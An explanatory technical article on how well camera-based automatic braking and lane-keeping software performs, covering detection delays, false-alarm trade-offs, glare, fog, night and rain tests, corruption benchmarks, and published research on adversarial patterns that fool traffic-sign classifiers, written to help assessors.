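The braking figure of 8 m/s² is realistic for a good car on a dry road, but not on many wet ones. ICAT's *AIS 185* (2026), an Indian standard for automatic braking, defines a dry road with good grip as one that allows braking of at least 9 m/s², or the vehicle's design maximum if that is lower. At 5 m/s², the stopping distance increases from 42 m to about 60 m, and recognition at 30 m leads to an impact at 63 km/h.

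The delay varies too. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, pointed out to NHTSA that the agency's tests of three vehicles, at 16 to 40 km/h, showed a spread of at least 0.15 seconds in the time to collision at which the brakes came on. If the same spread held at 80 km/h, a car braking at the latest point would travel 3.3 m further before braking than one braking at the earliest. If the earliest braking stopped the car just short of the obstacle, a car braking at the latest point would hit it at 26 km/h.

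### What it costs to wait for several images

A reflection may look like a pedestrian in one image and not in the next, while a real pedestrian should appear in nearly all of them. Software can therefore wait to brake until it has consistently recognized a pedestrian in several images, but the car keeps moving while the software waits.

Suppose the software needs five recognitions in a row, and each image has the same chance p of success, whatever happened in the others. Let E(n) be the average number of images needed for n in a row. To get there, the software first needs n − 1 in a row and then one more image. If that image fails, the count starts again from zero. So E(n) = E(n−1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(n), which rearranges to

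E(n) = (E(n−1) + 1) ÷ p, with E(0) = 0

Applying this five times gives the following averages at 30 images a second:

| Chance of recognition per image | Images needed | Time | Distance at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0.17 s | 4 m |
| 90% | 7 | 0.23 s | 5 m |
| 80% | 10 | 0.34 s | 8 m |
| 70% | 17 | 0.55 s | 12 m |
| 60% | 30 | 0.99 s | 22 m |

When the detection rate drops from 90% to 60%, the car travels about 17 m farther on average before it decides to brake. If a pedestrian comes into view 50 m ahead, a car with the 90% detector typically has 45 m left when it decides to brake, and stops in time. With the 60% detector, it typically has 28 m left and hits the pedestrian at 54 km/h. Some delays are much longer than average. In about one approach in nine, a car with the 60% detector takes more than two seconds to decide, and travels more than 44 m in that time.

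Some situations leave too little time to wait for several detections in a row. The Alliance gave NHTSA a simulation in which a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, or about ten images, to avoid a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction. If the system detects the pedestrian in 90% of images, waiting for five detections in a row would use up two-thirds of that time on average, and the brakes still need time to build up force.

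The calculation assumes that errors in different images are independent, but on the road they usually aren't. Whatever hides a pedestrian in one image, such as low sun, a smear or dark clothing, is normally still there a thirtieth of a second later. In an extreme case, the detector finds 60% of pedestrians in every image and the other 40% in none. Its success rate per image is still 60%, but the system confirms the first group in five images and never brakes for the second, so the calculated average of 30 images applies to neither group. An assessor therefore needs to know how long the gaps in detection last.

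Real rules also differ from five in a row. If the software counted five recognitions in total and ignored the gaps, the 60% detector would need only 5 ÷ 0.6, or about 8 images, but scattered false recognitions could then add up to a braking command. These are some of the rules that developers have published:

- Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, describe a camera-only brake for simulated driving that needs at least six measurements within one second, at ten images a second. It starts again after a missed detection or a jump of more than 4 m in the calculated distance. Six images span at least half a second, or 11 m at 80 km/h.
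- In the lidar system described in *The missing link* (2021), the tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses at ten frames a second. A real pedestrian survives a gap of most of a second, but so does a false one.
- Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, normally require several consecutive lidar scans, but their system brakes at once if an object is already close and blocks enough of the car's path.

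The last design takes time to confirm an object only when the car has time to wait. Its weakness is that it checks false objects least when they are close to the car.

### Why false alarms have to be so rare

A detector that raises a false alarm once in a million images is far too unreliable to control the brakes directly. A camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a car that braked for every false alarm would brake falsely about once every nine hours. Someone who drives an hour a day would experience this about every nine days, and a million such drivers would experience about 108,000 false brakings a day in total.

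Confirmation over five images reduces false braking, but by much less than it would if false alarms were independent. If they were, the chance of five in a row would be one in a million to the fifth power, or 10⁻³⁰, so it would never happen in the life of any fleet. But false alarms can persist from one image to the next. The overpass shadows and curved guardrails that truck drivers blamed in their comments, as Land Line reported, stay in view for many images. If just 1% of false alarms last for five images, the car brakes falsely once every 926 hours, which is a hundred times less often than with no filter.

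Nobody has a good public estimate of the actual rate of false braking. NHTSA found too little data to quantify it and assumed that its AEB rule would leave the rate unchanged. The introduction to UN Regulation No. 152, the international AEB regulation for cars, sets no number either. It states that false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off, according to the copy published by MarkLines, an automotive information service.

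### Moving the threshold

The confidence threshold controls both kinds of error, and an invented example shows how much reducing one can increase the other. Real pedestrians' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15, while harmless objects' scores follow one with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. In a degraded image, the pedestrians' mean falls to 0.55 and nothing else changes. The last two columns of the table apply the five-in-a-row rule at 80 km/h, again assuming independent errors.

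| Threshold | False alarms per harmless object per image | Pedestrians missed per image, clear | Missed, degraded | Distance to confirm, clear | Distance to confirm, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 44 | 2% | 16% | 4 m | 6 m |
| 0.5 | 1 in 740 | 9% | 37% | 5 m | 18 m |
| 0.6 | 1 in 32,000 | 25% | 63% | 10 m | 170 m |
| 0.7 | 1 in 3.5 million | 50% | 84% | 46 m | Too far to matter |

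In clear images, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts false alarms more than fortyfold and adds only 5 m of travel, but the same change disables the system when images are degraded. Engineers who choose a threshold from clear daylight images may therefore pick one that fails in the dark, and their daylight tests will not reveal the failure.

For the same reason, figures for missed or late detections are meaningless without the accompanying false-alarm rate. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) recommends comparing detectors at a fixed ratio of false alarms to real objects. Comparisons more often fix precision, the share of detections that are correct. The paper shows that a detector can then appear to react sooner merely because it became more confident in later images, when an early reaction was no longer possible.

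Hiratsuka and colleagues faced this trade-off. To reduce false braking, they narrowed the strip of road checked for threats to 1.3 m on either side of the planned path. Adding this emergency brake cut the average number of scenes with a collision that was the car's fault from 34 to 11 out of 150. Of the 12 such collisions left in one set of runs, half involved obstacles about 2 m to the side, which entered the narrowed strip too late or never. Other vehicles hit the car from behind in 25 scenes, up from 15. Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned the settings on the same 150 scenes, so results on new scenes would probably be worse.

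The trade-off gets harder as speed rises. With the delay and braking assumed above, the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision is 1.2 seconds before impact at 40 km/h, 1.9 seconds at 80 km/h and 3.0 seconds at 145 km/h. Steering around an obstacle takes roughly the same time at any speed. The software must therefore brake on a fast road while a driver could still comfortably steer clear, and it cannot determine whether the driver intends to. Toyota made a related objection to the US rule, arguing that AEB would have to act earlier at high speeds and could not predict what the driver ahead would do.

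NHTSA replied in 2024 that such objections were largely speculative because no petitioner had shown that false braking would become more common. This was fair, but the agency's own assumption that the rate would stay the same was equally speculative. In November 2026, when NHTSA proposed delaying the rule, it also asked the public for performance data on false-positive braking.

### How quickly a steering error uses up the lane

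A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.85 m of space on each side. If the software wrongly steers it with a lateral acceleration of a, the car reaches the line after

time = √(2 × 0.85 ÷ a)

At 1 m/s², which is gentle enough for an ordinary bend, that is 1.3 seconds. At 2 m/s² it is 0.9 seconds.

The driver has less time than this, because the correction must also stop the sideways drift that has already built up, which reaches 1 m/s after one second at 1 m/s². To stay within the lane, a driver who steers back at 1 m/s² must start within 0.9 seconds, and one who steers back sharply, at 3 m/s², must start within 1.1 seconds.

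Whether drivers can catch the error in time depends on what they are doing when it occurs. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an online article on partial automation, puts the time between a visible event and the start of a response at a fraction of a second at best, but says it can easily reach tens of seconds when the driver has to think rather than react by reflex. An alert driver with both hands on the wheel might respond soon enough, but one who first has to work out what the car is doing will not. These are general ranges, not measurements, so an assessor should ask the manufacturer for reaction times recorded in the car concerned, from drivers who did not expect the fault.

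### Limiting the force of a false command

Since some false commands will get through, designers also limit what any command can do. These limits make false activations milder, but they also weaken correct ones.

In this example, a car travelling at 80 km/h brakes falsely for one second, and the driver behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the false braking is at 8 m/s², the gap between the cars shrinks by 12 m before their speeds match. Capping the false braking at 5 m/s² reduces this to about 7 m. If the first car instead brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 33 m to avoid a crash, so limiting how long a false activation lasts matters more than limiting its force.

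Capping the deceleration can cause a collision when the hazard is real. A car that recognises an obstacle at 42 m just stops in time if it brakes at 8 m/s², but at 5 m/s² it hits the obstacle at 49 km/h. Regulators therefore also set a minimum. A 2026 proposal for the UN regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, defines emergency braking as a demand of at least 5.0 m/s². Hiratsuka and colleagues' system varies its deceleration between 3 and 8 m/s² according to need, which keeps responses to distant or doubtful threats mild. It still brakes hard when a false object appears close.

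The total change in speed can also be limited. The Volvo in the Tempe investigation could brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 43 mph and reduce its speed by at most 28 mph. A false activation at 43 mph would leave it moving at 15 mph or more, which is safer for following traffic than a stop. But from the same speed, the car would hit a real pedestrian at 15 mph even if the software recognised them in good time.

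A warning before braking gives the driver a chance to intervene, but it also requires the software to recognise the hazard earlier. The UN proposal would require the warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or when braking starts if there is too little time. At 80 km/h, the car travels 18 m in 0.8 seconds, so the software has to recognise the hazard at about 60 m instead of 42 m.

Designers limit both the steering torque and its effect on the car, which depends strongly on speed. In a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m, turning the front wheels by 1° produces a lateral acceleration of about 0.8 m/s² at 40 km/h and 3.2 m/s² at 80 km/h, ignoring tyre slip. Carmakers therefore usually take speed into account when they set the torque limit.

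openpilot is an open-source lane-centring and cruise control system from comma.ai. According to *Safety*, a page of its documentation, it follows the international standards ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, and steering at the system's steering limit would move the car 1 m sideways in 0.9 seconds. That corresponds to a constant acceleration of about 2.5 m/s², enough to use up the 0.85 m in 0.8 seconds. One stated aim is that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. In a lane of this width, the driver can do so only if already watching and ready to steer.

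A lower limit on lateral acceleration would give the driver more time, but the car also needs it to follow the road. At 80 km/h, following a bend with a radius of 165 m requires about 3 m/s². If the system is capped at 2.5 m/s², it falls short by 0.5 m/s² and the car drifts over the outside line in 1.8 seconds, even though the camera recognises the lane perfectly.

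## Testing with glare, darkness, weather and dirt

Glare, darkness, bad weather and dirt all shorten the distance at which the software recognises an obstacle, but they affect different parts of the image and different objects. An assessor who knows the cause can work out which objects the software will fail to recognise first, and choose a test that reveals the failure.

### Glare and darkness

Strong light degrades an image in two ways. Where it falls directly on the image sensor, the pixels reach their maximum level and record no detail (saturation), so a pedestrian in front of a low sun can disappear. Some of the light also scatters in the windscreen and lens, spreading a haze called veiling glare over the rest of the image. The haze reduces contrast because it adds the same brightness to an object and its background. For example, if a dark coat has a brightness of 50 and the wall behind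 it 100, the contrast (the difference divided by the background brightness) is 50%. If scattered sunlight adds 400 to both, they become 450 and 500, and the contrast falls to 10%.

The camera usually shortens its exposure in glare, which makes shaded parts of the scene even darker. The likely error is a missed detection, though reflections between the lens surfaces can also create bright spots that a detector misidentifies as lamps. A later section covers crashes that involved sun glare or fog while Tesla's system was in use.

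In the dark, the camera collects too little light. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so the count in a pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N from one image to the next. That variation is 1% at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. If the background gives 100 photons per pixel, a coat that reflects 20% less light gives about 80. The difference of 20 is not much larger than its random variation of about 13 (√180). A network can reduce this variation by averaging over many pixels, but an arm or a leg may be only two or three pixels wide.

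Distance makes this much worse when the headlights are the only source of light. A pedestrian twice as far away receives about a quarter of the light and covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera collects a sixteenth as much light from them. Low beams also point downwards, so they may leave a distant pedestrian's upper body almost unlit.

### Fog

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own. If an object has brightness L, the fog has brightness A, and d is the distance, the camera records

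L × exp(−βd) + A × (1 − exp(−βd))

Here β is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how quickly the fog removes light. Against a background of pure fog, the difference in brightness is (L − A) × exp(−βd). Dividing by A gives the contrast law

C = C0 × exp(−βd)

where C0 is the object's contrast without any fog in between. With β = 0.03 per metre, 28% of the contrast remains at 42 m, the distance a car needs to stop from 80 km/h in the earlier example. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3 ÷ β.

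| β per metre | Visibility | Contrast left at 20 m | Contrast left at 42 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 90% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 82% | 66% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 67% | 43% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 55% | 28% |
| 0.15 | 20 m | 5% | 0.2% |

Clothing matters more in fog than in clear air. If a detector needs a contrast of 10% and β is 0.03, it detects a coat with a C0 of 50% from 54 m away, in time to stop from 80 km/h. It detects a coat with a C0 of 20% only from 23 m away, so the car hits the pedestrian at 63 km/h. At night, fog also causes glare by reflecting the headlight beams.

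### Rain, dirt, blur and misalignment

| Cause | What happens in the image | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the glass | Each drop bends the light and distorts a patch of the image until the wiper clears it | Intermittent detection; broken lane lines |
| Wet road | The surface mirrors the sky and lamps, and paint loses contrast | Lost lane lines, or steering along a reflection or a sealed crack |
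| Spray from a truck | A dense, fast-changing cloud hides what is in front of it | Late detection of vehicles ahead |
| Dirt on the glass | A patch in a fixed position becomes dim or opaque | The same error in image after image |
| Condensation | Contrast falls over the whole image | Late detection at every distance |
| Motion blur | Edges smear along the direction of movement | Missed small objects; wrong box edges |
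| Camera misalignment | The image is sharp but points the wrong way | Objects placed in the wrong lane or at the wrong distance |

Dirt close to the lens is far out of focus, so its effect depends on its size relative to the lens opening. If the opening is 4 mm across, a 1 mm speck on the windscreen blocks about 6% of the light from the direction it covers, while a 10 mm splash of mud blocks all of it. Condensation reduces contrast much as fog does, but equally for near and far objects.

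The blur calculated earlier for a turning car is about 7 pixels, while a pedestrian 50 m away is only about 10 pixels wide. Replacing the windscreen or knocking the camera mount can misalign the camera, which checks of sharpness or brightness would not detect. If the camera points 1° to one side, the software places an object 50 m ahead about 0.9 m to the side of its true position, so a pedestrian on the kerb can appear to be in the lane.

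### Clear images of unfamiliar things

A detector can also fail on a sharp, well-lit image. Its training data may include few examples of an overturned lorry, a person crouching to change a tyre or a tractor with a wide implement. A hard-edged shadow can resemble an obstacle. A better camera or a cleaner windscreen does not solve these problems, and software that checks image quality is unlikely to raise an alarm because the image itself is good.

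An assessor can separate failures caused by the image from those caused by the network or its training data by changing one test condition at a time. If the car fails to stop for a crouching person at noon on a dry road, the cause is probably the training data or the design of the network. If it stops for that person at noon but not at night, the cause is more likely the image. Both causes can also contribute to the same failure, because a dim image lacks details that might have helped the network recognize an unusual object.

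### Tests in simulated rain

In 2021, AAA published the best-known track test of automatic braking and steering in simulated rain. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, its engineers carried a water tank and a high-pressure pump in the cargo area and sprayed the windscreen through a nozzle. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, told ABC News (2021) that these systems are often tested in "somewhat perfect conditions".

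With moderate to heavy simulated rain, cars approaching a stopped vehicle hit it in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph, according to AAA's *Rained Out*. Cars with lane keeping left their lane 69% of the time. The higher collision rate at 35 mph is consistent with the braking calculation. Under its assumptions about delay and braking, a car needs to recognise the stopped vehicle about 13 m away at 25 mph and 23 m away at 35 mph.

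AAA wetted the glass but not the road, so the tyres kept their dry grip. This isolates the effect of water on the camera's view, but it leaves out longer braking distances, spray from other traffic and reflections from a wet surface. The results are also totals across several cars, all now at least five years old, so readers can learn little from them about any one current model.

AAA also stamped a mixture of bugs, dirt and water onto the windscreen and found only minor differences, with no harm to performance. Small specks far out of focus should have little effect. The result does not cover a large splash of mud in front of the lens, or low sun shining on a dirty screen.

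### Night tests with reflective clothing

Newer track tests, such as AAA's 2025 night runs described earlier, have focused on darkness. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether street lighting and conspicuous clothing improved braking. They drove 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. All three cars had cameras, and two also had radar.

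The dummy crossed from either side in one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with 3 cm reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise the way a person moves. The researchers set the street lighting at 0, 10 or 20 lux. US highway guidance recommends 20 lux at crosswalks. They tested all 24 combinations of side, outfit and lighting with low beams, and two more combinations with high beams, running each up to three times.

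| Clothing and lighting | Honda CR-V, average speed reduction | Mazda CX-5, average speed reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Black, high beams, no street lighting | 40% | 68% |
| Black, low beams, no street lighting | 0% | 30% |
| Black, low beams, 10 lux | Some reduction | 31% |
| Black, low beams, 20 lux | Some reduction | 84% |
| White, low beams | More than 40% with street lighting | 34% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams | 0% at every level | 53% to 62% |
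| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% at every level | 0% at every level |

The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one, in which the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux of light. Over all 167 runs, the Honda hit the dummy 84% of the time, the Mazda 88% and the Subaru 2%. The Mazda hit it more often than the Honda but slowed more before impact, by an average of 41% compared with the Honda's 22%.

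Because Kidd and Spivey varied lighting and clothing separately, their results help distinguish failures caused by a poor image from those caused by an unfamiliar appearance. The Mazda responded much better to black clothing at 20 lux, so lack of light was probably the main problem in that case. But even at 20 lux, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for black clothes with the strips, although both slowed for the same clothes without them. The researchers suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a complete person. At least one of these two cars had radar, so a second sensor did not guarantee a response.

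The study is small and includes no statistical tests. The researchers also note that real road workers' clothing places reflective strips on bright fluorescent material, which might preserve the human shape, but they did not test this. IIHS president David Harkey nevertheless called it "untenable" that safety clothing might make people harder to recognise, in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

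Cars with good ratings still had these failures. Before 2024, IIHS gave separate night ratings, and the CR-V had earned "advanced" and the Forester "superior" (Carrier Management, 2025). The dummies in the standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed requirements for dummies may encourage manufacturers to design for the dummy, and recommend that testing organisations vary its clothing.

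### Flashing emergency lights

Emergency lights produce glare that changes rapidly. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of these lights after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They recorded a car with flashing roof lights using the cameras of two partially automated cars, including a Tesla Model 3, and five simpler driver assistance devices. They then ran four publicly available detectors on the recordings.

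In one 30-second recording from the Tesla's camera, the lights were off for the first half and on for the second. The detectors' confidence that a car was present stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. Once the lights were on, it rose and fell repeatedly, dropping below 0.4 in three of the detectors. In the most extreme pair of images, one detector's confidence in the same car was 0.98 and then 0.03.

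The researchers also measured one set of lights with an optical sensor and found a peak at about 1.3 flashes a second. The detectors' confidence fluctuated at the same frequency, which is strong evidence that the lights caused the fluctuation. The effect was worse in complete darkness, where one detector's lowest score for a car 5 m away was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in bright daylight.

The effect on braking depends on how the low scores are spread over time. With red and blue lights, a detector called Faster R-CNN scored the car below 0.4 in 20% of images. Suppose the braking software receives 30 images a second and brakes only after five in a row score at least 0.4. If the low scores come in one block of about five images per flash, they delay braking by at most nine images, or 7 m at 80 km/h. The software never brakes if every fifth image scores too low, because it never gets five detections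 in a row.

Feldman and colleagues added three object trackers and found that they did not compensate for the lost detections. The evidence for this is limited because the published comparison is of confidence scores, and a production tracker might keep following an object through a short gap in detection, as described earlier. The study did not test the cars' own software or their braking, and it does not establish what caused the 16 crashes. NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

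Their proposed remedy, called Caracetamol, has four parts. A neural network removes the flare from each image, and a copy of the detector, retrained on night images with artificial flashes, examines the result. The original detector examines the unaltered image in parallel, so that no existing detection is lost, and a final step combines the two sets of detections. The researchers tested the flare removal and retraining on real videos of emergency vehicles:

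| Detector | Average confidence, before and after | Share of scores above 0.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 51% → 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 71% → 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 47% → 56% |

Flare removal added about 5 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone raised the average to 0.80, and removing the flare improved it very little. For YOLOv3, the share of scores above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, which would matter in a car with a high threshold unless the original detector made up for the loss. The measures cover only vehicles that were actually present, so they don't count any false alarms caused by combining two detectors' output.

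### How corruption benchmarks work

Track tests are slow and can cover only a few conditions, so researchers also alter ordinary images with known contents by computer and measure how much worse a network performs on them. The template for this work is ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions, grouped as noise, blur, weather and digital effects, at five levels of severity. The corruptions are for testing only, because the aim is to measure how a network performs on corruptions that were not in its training data.

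Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, extended the method to detectors. They used average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed and false detections over the whole range of confidence thresholds. They averaged it over all 15 corruptions and five severities, then calculated

relative performance = average score on corrupted images ÷ score on clean images

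On street scenes, Faster R-CNN scored 36.4 on clean images and 12.2 on corrupted ones, keeping about 33% of its performance. On a set of simpler everyday photographs, it kept 60%. The researchers point out that the street scenes contain many small objects, and small objects in a car's camera image are often the distant ones that the car most needs to detect early.

How bad an image looks is a poor guide to how much the corruption harms performance. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog and added brightness changed many pixel values but often did less harm than noise that altered only a few pixels. A person who judges test images by eye may therefore misjudge which corruptions are most harmful.

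Later benchmarks test networks that also locate objects in three dimensions. For *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar, including sensor misalignment and moving objects. They applied these to the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes, creating KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, and to a third dataset. Of the 24 networks tested, those that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. Corruptions caused by motion reduced performance the most overall.

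RoboBEV is a benchmark for networks that combine several cameras' images into a map seen from above. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, used it to test 33 networks with eight corruptions at three severities. Their score combines detection with errors in position, size, direction and speed. Two of the networks show why an assessor needs the absolute scores as well as the relative ones:

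| | DETR3D | Sparse4D |
|---|---|---|
| Score on clean images | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Share kept, average of all corruptions | 71% | 55% |
| Share kept in darkness | 66% | 46% |
| Share kept in snow | 45% | 42% |
| Average score on corrupted images | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Sparse4D's clear advantage in good conditions disappears, on average, in bad ones. Averages also hide severe weaknesses. One version of the BEVerse network scored 0.47 on clean images but kept only about 13% of that score in simulated darkness.

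Results under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. The nuScenes-C of Xie and colleagues has eight corruptions, while the nuScenes-C of Dong and colleagues draws on a set of 27. *DriveFlow* (2025) uses a KITTI-C with 13 corruptions, although the original has 24. An assessor should ask whether the developers trained on the test corruptions. When Xie and colleagues did this with one network, the share of its score that it kept on corrupted images rose from 60% to 74%. They advise against this when comparing networks.

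Most of these figures describe networks several years old, which manufacturers may since have replaced with better ones. Recent papers still use the same tests. For example, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) compares newer designs on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. But *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), which tests detectors trained only in clear weather, says the robustness of modern detectors in bad weather has still not been studied enough. A manufacturer that claims newer networks have solved the problem therefore needs to show test results for those networks.

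No benchmark score can be converted directly into a braking distance. The calculations in the previous section use the rate of missed detections at each distance, measured at the car's own detection threshold, and average precision does not provide that rate.

### Whether synthetic weather predicts losses on real roads

Some researchers have also tested networks on real bad weather. In each row below, the network had trained only on images from good conditions.

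| Condition | Images | Network | Share of score kept | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, β = 0.02 | Synthetic | Faster R-CNN | 51% | Michaelis and colleagues |
| Rain | Real | Faster R-CNN | 99% | Michaelis and colleagues |
| Snow | Real | Faster R-CNN | 85% | Michaelis and colleagues |
| Night | Real | Faster R-CNN | 72% | Michaelis and colleagues |
| Rain | Real | FCOS3D | 83% | Xie and colleagues |
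| Night | Real | FCOS3D | 22% | Xie and colleagues |

The losses on real images are mostly smaller than the 67% average for synthetic corruptions, partly because the real weather was mild. Many of the "rainy" images used to test Faster R-CNN show only wet roads. The two night results differ so much partly because FCOS3D has the harder task of estimating each object's distance, size and speed from camera images. The two results also come from different datasets, so a loss measured with one network on one set of roads may not apply to other networks or roads.

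Some methods that raise scores on synthetic tests also seem to help in real conditions. Michaelis and colleagues added copies with altered textures to Faster R-CNN's training images, which raised its score on corrupted street scenes by 41%. The same method raised its scores in real rain, snow and darkness by only 1% to 5%. *DriveFlow* likewise reports gains in real rain and at night from a method also tested on synthetic corruptions.

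In the same experiment, however, training only on the altered copies raised the score on corrupted street scenes from 12.2 to 14.7 but lowered the score on a separate set of real night images from 21.5 to 16.8. Someone who relied on the synthetic test alone would have chosen the network that did worse on the real night images.

Dong and colleagues report that their networks' performance in synthetic weather was consistent with performance in real bad weather, though they accept that a gap remains. Xie and colleagues compared the distribution of pixel brightness in synthetic and real images and found similar trends. This is weak evidence that the synthetic images are realistic, because they also found that motion blur hardly changes that distribution but still causes a large loss of performance.

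Synthetic fog can also be too thin. The fog images in the table above come from Foggy Cityscapes, which has three versions, with β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. By the usual definition, visibility in the thickest is about 150 m. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes DENSE, a real dataset from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. Visibility in its fog samples is 20 to 100 m. For an object 42 m away, the thickest synthetic fog leaves 43% of the contrast, while real fog with a visibility of 20 m leaves 0.2%. RoboBEV sets its fog by thickness and smoothness instead of β, so its results cannot be matched to a visibility in metres.

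Dong and colleagues note that researchers often collect real test sets in different cities and with different cameras from the training images, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the weather. Many are also small. Foggy Driving, a set of real fog images, contains only 101, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). If a detector finds 70 of 100 pedestrians in such a set, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 61% to 79%, even if the detections are independent. A set of that size could reveal a complete failure in fog, but it could not reliably distinguish a detector that misses a quarter of pedestrians from one that misses a third.

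## Testing with images altered on purpose

Fog, darkness and dirt occur by chance, so a tester can sample them and estimate how often the software will fail. An attacker, by contrast, looks for one failure and then repeats it. An adversarial input is anything an attacker places or projects in the scene, or does to the camera, to make the software err. A detector that is right on 99.9% of ordinary images may still be wrong every time on a pattern designed against it, so its average error rate is a poor guide to how well it resists attack.

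### What the attacker can reach, know and want

A success rate is meaningful only together with a threat model, which describes the attacker's access, knowledge and aim.

In most published experiments, researchers change something outside the car, such as a traffic sign, the road surface, the back of another vehicle or a pedestrian's clothes. Some project an image onto the road or show one on an electronic billboard. An attacker could also shine light into the camera, or cover part of it while the car is parked. None of these methods requires breaking into the car's computers.

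A "white-box" attacker has full knowledge of the network and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A "black-box" attacker must either work from the output alone or develop the pattern on a different, publicly available network and hope it also works on the car's. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, assume full knowledge. They argue that an attacker can buy or rent the same car and reverse-engineer it, as researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had already done with Tesla's Autopilot. White-box results therefore show what a skilled and patient attacker could do, and most people would do worse.

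| Aim | Error in the software | Possible effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | It does not detect a real object | No braking for a pedestrian or a stop sign |
| Invent | It detects an object that is not there | False braking, or a false speed limit |
| Relabel | It detects the object but assigns the wrong class | A stop sign read as a speed limit |
| Move | It puts an object or lane line in the wrong place | Steering out of the lane, or braking for a parked car |

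### How an attacker optimises a pattern

An attacker reverses the training process, keeping the network fixed and adjusting a pattern in small steps until the output is wrong.

A pattern calculated for one photograph usually fails on the road, where distance, angle, light and printing all change the pixels. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore optimised a single pattern over many views at once. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that minimises

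average over views t of J(f(t(x + δ)), y) + λ × size of δ

Here x is the object's normal appearance, and t produces one view of the altered object, for example from far away or in poor light. The network is f, and y is the wrong answer the attacker wants. J is the loss, which is small when the network's output is close to y. The number λ sets how heavily to penalise a conspicuous change. To hide an object, the attacker replaces J with a measure of the detector's confidence that the object is there.

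Eykholt and colleagues also confined the change to the object's surface and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. They used real photographs as well as computer-generated views, because simulation alone may miss physical effects.

Averaging over views makes a pattern robust, but an average success rate doesn't show at which distances the pattern works, which can determine whether the car stops in time. Suppose a car needs 20 m to stop. One pattern hides a stop sign in every image taken from 40 m to 20 m away and in none taken closer, while another does the opposite. Both succeed in 50% of images taken at equal intervals over those 40 m. The first leaves the car too little room to stop, but the second has no effect because the car has already detected the sign and begun to brake.

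### Altered signs

Eykholt and colleagues tested a stop sign on two classifiers they had built. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, then filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images in which the classifier classified the stop sign as the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

| Change to the sign | Classifier | Stationary images | Images from the moving car |
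|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 67% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 85% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | Mainly German signs | 80% | 88% |

The US classifier always read the unaltered sign correctly, so the changes caused the errors. But no car acted on any of the outputs, and the researchers cropped each image by hand to show only the sign. When they cropped more randomly, the abstract stickers made the US classifier report the chosen speed limit in about 70% of images and the other classifier in about 60%.

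A car's software has to find a sign in the whole image as well as identify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that altered signs did not yet fool standard detectors, which do both. Eykholt and colleagues replied that their experiment concerned classifiers, which only identify the sign, and that they had since extended the method to a detector called YOLO.

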